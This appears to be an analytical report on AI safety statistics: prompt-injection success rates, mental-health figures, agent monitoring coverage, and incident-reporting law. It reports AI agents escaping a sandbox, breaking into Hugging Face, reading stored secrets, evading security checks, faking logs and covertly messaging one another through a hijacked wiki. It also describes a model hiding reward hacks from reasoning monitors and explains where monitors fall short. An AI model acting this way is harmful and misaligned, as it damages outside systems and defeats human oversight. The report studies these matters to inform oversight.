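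A model could also reach a failure rate of zero by refusing everything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a separate test of harmless requests that would expose this. Failure rates also depend on the written instructions a model receives. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. In a new test of conversations about elections, Anthropic distinguished failed answers from borderline ones. If 3 answers in 100 fail and another 9 are borderline, a developer can report a failure rate of either 3 or 12 percent.

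### One attempt or a hundred

Many of the attack success rates in Anthropic's cards concern prompt injection, in which a web page or document that a model reads contains an attacker's instructions. An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

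1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent for 10 attempts and over 99 percent for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's tests of that model against "very strong" attacks.

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7 percent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
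|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 10 | 38 percent | 33.6 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent | 63 percent |

The formula is roughly right for 10 attempts and far too high for 100, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and most of the remaining attempts go into scenarios where the model nearly always resists. A simple mixture of two kinds of scenario comes close to all three results. If attacks succeed on 7.5 percent of attempts in 63 percent of scenarios and never succeed in the other 37 percent, the rates are 4.7, 34 and 63 percent for 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

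Under that mixture, a thousand attempts would succeed in no more scenarios than a hundred attempts would. But other mixtures fit the same three numbers, including some in which attacks on the hard scenarios eventually succeed, so 63 percent may not be a ceiling. The measured rate can also change if attempts depend on one another. It falls when an attacker keeps trying small variations on one idea, because they tend to fail together, and rises when an attacker learns from each failure.

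The number of attempts also affects how good a safeguard looks. Suppose a safeguard lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 5 percent to 1 percent, and attempts are independent. The chance of a successful attack falls by 80 percent if the attacker tries once. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99 to 63 percent, a reduction of about a third. A developer could accurately report either reduction. The single-attempt figure is more useful for judging the risk from a stray malicious web page, and the 100-attempt figure for judging the risk from a determined attacker who can automate attempts.

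### One model at 0 and 79 percent

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat picked out results that show how much these rates can differ.

| Where the model was working | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0 percent |
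| A computer's graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8 percent |
| A computer's graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6 percent |
| A computer's graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1 percent |

With a starting rate of 17.8 percent, the formula would give more than 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt, so scenarios here probably varied in difficulty as well. A company that uses the model only for restricted coding tasks can reasonably look at the first row, but someone who lets it operate a desktop computer should look at the others. A single average over all the settings would mislead both.

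Sometimes a system card or web page mentions many attempts but reports the success rate per attempt. On a page about its defences against prompt injection in web browsers, Anthropic reported attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 8.0 percent with no added safeguards, 7.6 percent with its old ones and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the total number of attacks. A reader could mistake 1.4 percent for the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

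The difference can be very large. If an attacker makes 100 attacks in each of 25 environments and 35 of them succeed, the success rate per attack is 1.4 percent. The share of environments the attacker broke into could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all 35 successes were in one environment, to 100 percent, if every environment had at least one.

A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios the model will meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent by the usual statistical rule (3 divided by 129). That is a very good result, but real attackers choose their scenarios and can invent new ones, so the sample is not random as the rule requires.

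### OpenAI's figures on mental-health conversations

A developer also has to estimate how often conversations about suicide or psychosis occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives such estimates, together with the improvement from a new version of GPT-5. It counts an answer as undesired if the answer does not fully comply with OpenAI's guides, which mental-health experts reviewed.

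| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07 percent | 0.15 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Share of messages | 0.01 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.03 percent |
| Fall in undesired answers, live use | 65 percent | 65 percent | About 80 percent |
| Fall on hard cases, graded by clinicians | 39 percent | 52 percent | 42 percent |
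| Compliance on hard cases, graded automatically | 27 to 92 percent | 77 to 91 percent | 50 to 97 percent |

The Decoder calculated that these small shares of roughly 800 million weekly users come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding the three figures would count some people more than once.

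A share of users is larger than a share of messages because one relevant conversation in the week is enough to include someone, just as a hundred attempts are more likely to produce a success than one. For suicide, the definitions also differ. OpenAI counted users whose conversations had explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The *ChatGPT* article on the German technology site heise online reported the 0.15 percent as a share of conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations, but OpenAI's figure was for people.

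The reporting period also affects the number. A weekly figure of 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning could mean a four-week total of 1.2 million if they were the same people every week, or 4.8 million if they were different people each week.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If 400,000 of the 800 million users were truly at risk, and a detector found 80 percent of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The reported share would be 0.14 percent, when the true share was 0.05 percent. A stricter detector would flag fewer people by mistake but miss more of those at risk.

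OpenAI reported percentage reductions in undesired answers but did not give their rate in live use before or after the update. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had received an undesired answer each week, a 65 percent cut would lower the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If the rate had been one in a hundred, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200. The rates from the hard cases cannot be used instead, because OpenAI picked those conversations as highly likely to produce an undesired answer and said that the error rates do not represent average use.

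OpenAI had good reasons for testing on hard cases. Relevant conversations are too rare for live traffic alone to give a good measurement, and a test that a model already passes perfectly cannot show further progress. But the size of the reported improvement depends on which measurement is used. OpenAI's summary at the top of the page used the 65 to 80 percent reduction in undesired responses from live use, while the clinicians' grades show a reduction of 39 to 52 percent. On the automatically graded cases about psychosis and related problems, the share of undesired responses fell from 73 to 8 percent, an 89 percent reduction.

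Those three results differ in the conversations used, who graded the answers and which older model served as the baseline. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the live and automated results are relative to the previous GPT-5. heise online described the switch as unexplained. GPT-4o may have been the more natural comparison for people who had used it for a long time. But because the baselines differ, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 39 and 65 percent comes from harder conversations.

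Even the expert clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Suppose two clinicians each reject 30 answers out of 100 and agree on 74. Each then rejects 13 answers that the other accepts, and both reject the same 17. The failure rate is 17 percent if both must reject an answer, 43 percent if one rejection is enough, and 30 percent if a developer averages their individual rates.

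OpenAI has continued to change what it measures. In May 2026, it described work on recognising risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only from signals spread across many messages. It also developed tests that simulate extended mental-health conversations, which should catch failures that tests of single answers would miss. These tests also make new results harder to compare with those of October 2025, when OpenAI said that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones.

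### Google's count of openly discussed shortcuts

Developers also measure reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They can find it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since models often mention their shortcuts there. This method works only as long as models keep mentioning them.

Google found an example in one of its own training runs, in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. It described the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and gave the details in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent over the run, while features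 of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A developer that searched only the reasoning for those terms would have reported a large improvement, although the behaviour probably got worse. If hacks rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or about 10 percent. The count of terms fell much more, by 61 percent, presumably because it also falls when a model mentions a hack once instead of several times.

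Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may differ in a larger one. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

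This differs from gaming a figure by redefining it, because nobody at Google was trying to improve a published number. Training alone caused the measure to stop tracking what it was supposed to track. Cheng raises a related worry about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Google released that model before the test for this ability existed, so no system card published at the time could have reported the result.

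### When the test changes

Most safety tests become less useful as models improve. Once almost every model has a near-perfect score, the remaining differences may be noise, so developers replace the test. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards. Anthropic would have learned little by repeating tests that its models already passed.

When a developer replaces a test with a harder one, the new failure rates can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose last year's model failed 2 percent of an easy test and this year's fails 10 percent of a harder one. The newer model seems five times worse. But if the developer also runs last year's model on the harder test and it fails 20 percent, the newer model's failure rate on that test is half the older model's.

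Anthropic's prompt-injection results have a break of this kind. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, used in the Opus 4.5 card, because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks cover coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces.

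With one attempt, the attack success rate was 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5 on the old benchmark and 0.2 percent for Opus 5 on the new one. Some of this more than 20-fold difference may come from the attacks rather than the models. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark, so its results can be compared directly with those of Opus 5. Between those two models, the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.2 percent with one attempt and from 5.5 to 2.0 percent with 15.

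The number of attempts also changed, from 10 and 100 to 15. The formula again can't replace a measurement, because starting from Opus 4.8's 0.5 percent, it predicts 7.2 percent at 15 attempts, almost a third above the measured rate.

Reported attack success rates can also rise from one model to the next. In the restricted coding environment, attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker, which adjusts to the model's responses, succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts at coding tasks without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. These percentages alone don't show whether the newer model is easier to attack, faced a better attacker, or was tested in a less restricted environment. Results for Opus 4.8 also vary with the attack used. Single attempts from the new benchmark's collection of attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time,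 compared with 7.03 percent for the adaptive attacker.

If rates for a single model can differ by a factor of 14, rates from two developers' cards are rarely worth comparing. Each company writes its own prompts and sets its own threshold for failure. Google's report, for instance, evaluates both how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to ignore its restrictions, and how severe those jailbreaks are. A developer that counts only severe jailbreaks will report a lower rate than one that counts every forbidden answer, even if their models behave identically. A developer may also report a higher rate only because it hired better attackers.

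A shared test removes many of these differences. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92 percent, compared with 63 percent for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, so The Decoder could reasonably rank Opus 4.5 first. But a developer that helps build a test, as Anthropic did with the newer benchmark, may know more about it than its rivals do. It could also train a model on similar attacks, which would lower the attack success rate on that test more than the risk from new attacks. Anthropic reduced that problem in its browser tests of Opus 4.8 by using 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training.

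## How much of AI agents' activity is monitored

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of, so developers also monitor their models in use. Most of this monitoring concerns agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Monitoring coverage is the share of agents' activity that a system checks for harmful behaviour. To report it, a developer has to decide which agents to include and what counts as monitoring them.

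Anthropic gave figures for August 2026 in its September post on the pace of AI development. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and every action they took there passed through a monitor. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did), and about 50 high-priority cases reached people.

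| Claim | Anthropic's figure | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Every action on one platform | 100 percent of that platform's actions |
| Actions blocked | One in 47,000 decisions | 0.002 percent, or at least 21,000 blocks |
| Transcripts flagged | 100,000 a week | An unknown share, without the total number of transcripts |
| Cases read by people | 50 a week | One in 2,000 flagged transcripts, if each case is one transcript |

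The first system blocks single actions before they happen, while the second reviews transcripts and can find a pattern that no single action reveals. The second system flags more transcripts in a week than the first blocks actions in every billion decisions, so it must look at more than what the first one blocked. The numbers therefore don't form a single funnel from a billion actions to 50 cases.

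"Every action passed through a monitor" also doesn't mean that a person saw every action. Sending people so few cases is reasonable, since most flags are probably false alarms and reviewers who read thousands of harmless transcripts would soon stop paying attention. But the figure of 50 a week may depend more on how much the reviewers can read than on how often agents misbehave. If the number of agents doubled and the reviewers still read 50 cases a week, the share of activity that people check would halve, but the published number would stay the same.

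A human reader can also make the wrong decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, partly because long use of AI systems wears down the skills that overseers need. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem in model training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for too long.

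### What "every action" leaves out

Anthropic's agents also work outside the most-used platform, though that platform is a sensible place to start. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on that report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic is covered by the company's offline monitors, which examine activity after it has happened. These monitors also send about 50 cases a week to researchers, so they are probably the second system in the September figures.

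| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The output | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The output | 5 percent |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The output and the prompt before it | 25 percent |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The output and the prompt before it | 0.2 percent |
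| Everything else | The output and the prompt before it | 0.02 percent, inconsistently |

Anthropic could report several accurate coverage figures from this table. It could also report that about half of the text from common agent software reached the more thorough monitor at some point. That is about twice the 25 percent sampling rate, presumably because an agent's prompt usually contains the earlier part of its task, so the monitor can read much of what came before when it samples one action. If a task has four equally long steps and the monitor samples each with a probability of 25 percent, it will see 49 percent of the text on average.

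Low sampling rates are less alarming when tasks are long, because the monitor is more likely to sample at least one action. If it samples each action independently at a rate of 0.2 percent, that chance is 18 percent for a task with 100 actions and 86 percent for a task with 1,000. Even so, according to the commentary, all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

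These rates come from a report covering February to July. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", but gave no percentage. It also said its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

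The risk report describes a case involving unmonitored agents. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem, although offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

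Sub-agents also complicate the count of 30,000, because an agent with 20 sub-agents could count as one agent or as 21. Wheatley reported that Anthropic measures oversight partly because agents now hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents.

Suppose a company monitors every agent action on its main platform, which carries 70 percent of its agent activity. It monitors a 5 percent sample of another 20 percent of activity and none of the remaining 10 percent. The company can say that it monitors every action on its main platform, but its overall coverage is 71 percent. Readers need the platform's share of all agent activity to calculate that figure, and the company's claim does not include it.

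A company may also not know what it has left out. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them that dated from January.

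Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but the July scan could also have been described as complete, since Anthropic had scanned every transcript it thought relevant.

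### Why a low block rate is ambiguous

A rate of one block in 47,000 decisions could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful. It could also mean that the monitor blocks only the most blatantly harmful actions, or that it fails to detect harmful ones.

Data from Olickel (2026), *Models watching models*, show how much the threshold matters. He used a small classifier to give 220,297 real actions by AI agents a risk score between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 3,814 of them, or one in 58. His counts for each band of scores imply that a cut-off of 0.7 would flag 293 actions, one in about 750, and a cut-off of 0.9 would flag only 5, one in about 44,000. So the same actions could produce a rate close to Anthropic's or one hundreds of times higher, depending on the cut-off. But a cut-off of 0.9 would miss one of the hazards Olickel lists, in which an agent went beyond the scope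 of its task, because it scored 0.82. Olickel found the classifier useful but would not trust it to keep agents secure.

Developers have good reasons to set a high threshold for blocking. A mistaken block interrupts someone's work, and staff who are often blocked by mistake will look for ways to work without the monitor. A system that only flags transcripts for later review can use a lower threshold. The table shows three hypothetical companies whose monitors each block 21,000 out of a billion actions.

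| Company | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved agents | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 20,100 |
| Some harmful behaviour, fairly good monitor | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Much harmful behaviour, poor monitor | 210,000 | 21,000 | 189,000 | 0 |

The block rate is the same in all three, but the monitors miss 10, 20 and 90 percent of harmful actions. A developer that publishes a block rate should therefore also publish the monitor's measured miss rate and, preferably, the share of blocks that were mistakes.

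Developers measure a monitor's miss rate by staging harmful behaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it, because reading a random sample of the actions it allowed is impractical. At the company with the fairly good monitor, only one in 200,000 allowed actions is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 to expect to find one. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of a METR study from the spring, reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught more than 80 percent of artificial cases, so it missed less than a fifth.

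That rate can't be applied directly to the August blocks, because it comes from several months earlier and whoever stages the cases decides how hard they are to detect. Anthropic already does this kind of testing on its offline monitors and includes evaluations of them in its August risk report. A miss rate for the blocking monitor, measured on cases like those on the platform, would make the one in 47,000 figure much easier to interpret.

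The miss rate also needs frequent updating. BestHub reports METR's finding that stronger monitoring models caught stronger agents more often, so a new version of either the monitor or the agent can change the miss rate. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a companion study of models the institute tested before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected, so a company's monitors could catch less and less over the years even if its coverage stayed at 100 percent.

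### OpenAI's coverage

In the August 2026 post where it reported the 20 percent compute overhead, OpenAI said that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it judged riskiest and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. Starting with the work that seems most dangerous is reasonable, since monitoring takes compute. But a company then has to guess where the danger is before it has looked, and Anthropic's incidents in lightly sampled traffic suggest that such guesses can be wrong.

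In the spring, OpenAI took part with Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot study of the agents that developers use internally, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to BestHub, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of agent traffic evaded its automated monitors. If "evaded" means that the traffic never passed through a monitor, OpenAI's coverage was above 99.9 percent. If it means that monitors processed the traffic but failed to flag something harmful, the figure doesn't measure coverage. The first meaning seems more likely, because a company can more easily count the traffic its monitors didn't receive than the harm they didn't detect.

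OpenAI's spring figure of 99.9 percent coverage is hard to reconcile with its August statement unless the two cover different activity. "Agent traffic" may have meant the agents that staff use for daily work, while the August post was mainly about training and testing runs. Both statements could then be accurate, and someone who read only the percentage would have had no reason to suspect that some runs with tools went unmonitored. OpenAI's 99.9 percent is also not comparable to Anthropic's 100 percent, which covers the actions on a single platform.

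### METR's review of the unpublished evidence

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models. The reviewers worked from the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic removed before publication. Examples in that material led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic had been right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards.

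METR's review was fairly light. METR relied only on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

Anthropic had a strong reason to withhold the examples. According to the cybersecurity commentary, it left specific weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, where people or future models might learn from them. But omitting the weaknesses while publishing the coverage numbers makes the monitoring look better than it is, even if every published number is correct.

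Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to this finding, but it had addressed the general problem five days before the review came out, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions, and it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before this arrangement and did not have that access.

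METR's next assessment, in November, tested the new approach on a different subject, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted evidence. Evaluators could treat monitoring figures the same way, stating whether the withheld evidence makes a figure look better or worse without describing any gap in the monitoring.

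## Which events the law counts as safety incidents

California, New York and the European Union each define in law which events count as safety incidents, and the largest developers must report events that meet these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Those events and two cases that came to light soon afterwards amount to zero, one, six or ten incidents, depending on the law and how one reads it.

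### The three definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident". It defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.
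- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

SB 53 also contains a second definition of "critical safety incident", which helps determine which employees get whistleblower protection. Under this definition, theft of a model's weights counts even if it only damages property. A theft that hurt nobody could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions but not under the reporting requirement.

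New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's four kinds of reportable incident but sets a shorter deadline for reporting them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers did not have to report incidents under it in 2026.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the reporting deadlines.

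| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, except in deception cases | Same as California | Serious harm of the kinds listed in the Act; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Exclusion for tests or research | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same as California | Research, testing and development before a model is on the market, except testing in real-world conditions |
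| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No regular summary |

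Both states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so it is unclear whether a break-in that did little damage counts as one. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves the reporting criteria open. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models.

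The EU requires much more detail than the states do. A California report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Companies that follow the EU code must also explain the chain of events and its root cause, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

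### What the agents did

To test agents' hacking skills, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a monitoring tool, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems.

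Anthropic's four incidents, the last of which it found in August, also happened during cybersecurity tests, but its models did not have to break out of a sealed environment. Anthropic had accidentally left them in an unsealed one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

In September, OpenAI confirmed another case, which outside researchers discovered. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts.

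### Whether California required a report

Nobody died or was physically injured in any of these cases, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. That rules out three of California's four kinds of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the legal research institute LawAI, tests the Hugging Face break-in against the fourth, deception of the developer, and concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it.

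The clause has three conditions, and people disagree about all of them. The first is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before it was public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence published since then makes deception easier to argue. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they had faked parts of their own activity logs. The clause does not mention intention, although one could still argue that the agents were using every available means to finish a task and did not intend to deceive.

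The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skills. The exclusion would not cover a developer that tests for one kind of misbehaviour and gets another.

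Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most capability improvements raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Less than a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). The law sets no baseline for the increase, so a developer can compare the risk with whatever it had already expected.

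This clause requires deception against the developer, so what the agents did inside OpenAI, such as reading the monitoring tool's credentials, matters more than what they did to Hugging Face, an outside company. The clause is hard to apply to Anthropic's four incidents for the same reason. They affected four outside systems, but if Anthropic left the models with internet access, the models did not have to deceive Anthropic to get out.

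If the Hugging Face case qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. An internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. Staff linked an alert to the test on 27 June but decided not to stop it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in. Counting fifteen days from each date, the deadline would fall around mid-June, on 12 July or on 5 August. The earliest of these was weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour period will start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room to wait for certainty.

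California's law did not apply to the incident, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. OpenAI opposed that bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

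### The European research exemption

California's exclusion depends on the purpose of an evaluation, while Europe's depends mainly on whether the model is on the market, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before then. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. OpenAI has said the main model behind the break-in was an internal research model it never released.

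One argument against this reading is that the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out. OpenAI had a duty to report the incident if a single released model is enough to bring it under the Act, but may not have if the duty depends on which model did most of the work.

The other argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but its agents ended up attacking a real company's system. The system's ownership matters because an agent that stayed inside OpenAI's own network would be much easier to describe as part of a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

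The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. The Commission's reading could remove most of the exemption for any model that a company's staff use, which would be a large change to make case by case.

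Even without the exemption, someone would have to decide whether the harm was serious. The Hugging Face break-in fits the code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fairly well. The wiki is harder to place because nothing was stolen and no one has shown measurable harm. OpenAI filed an incident report on it anyway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so the public cannot tell whether it came without undue delay.

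### The Commission's questions and planned investigations

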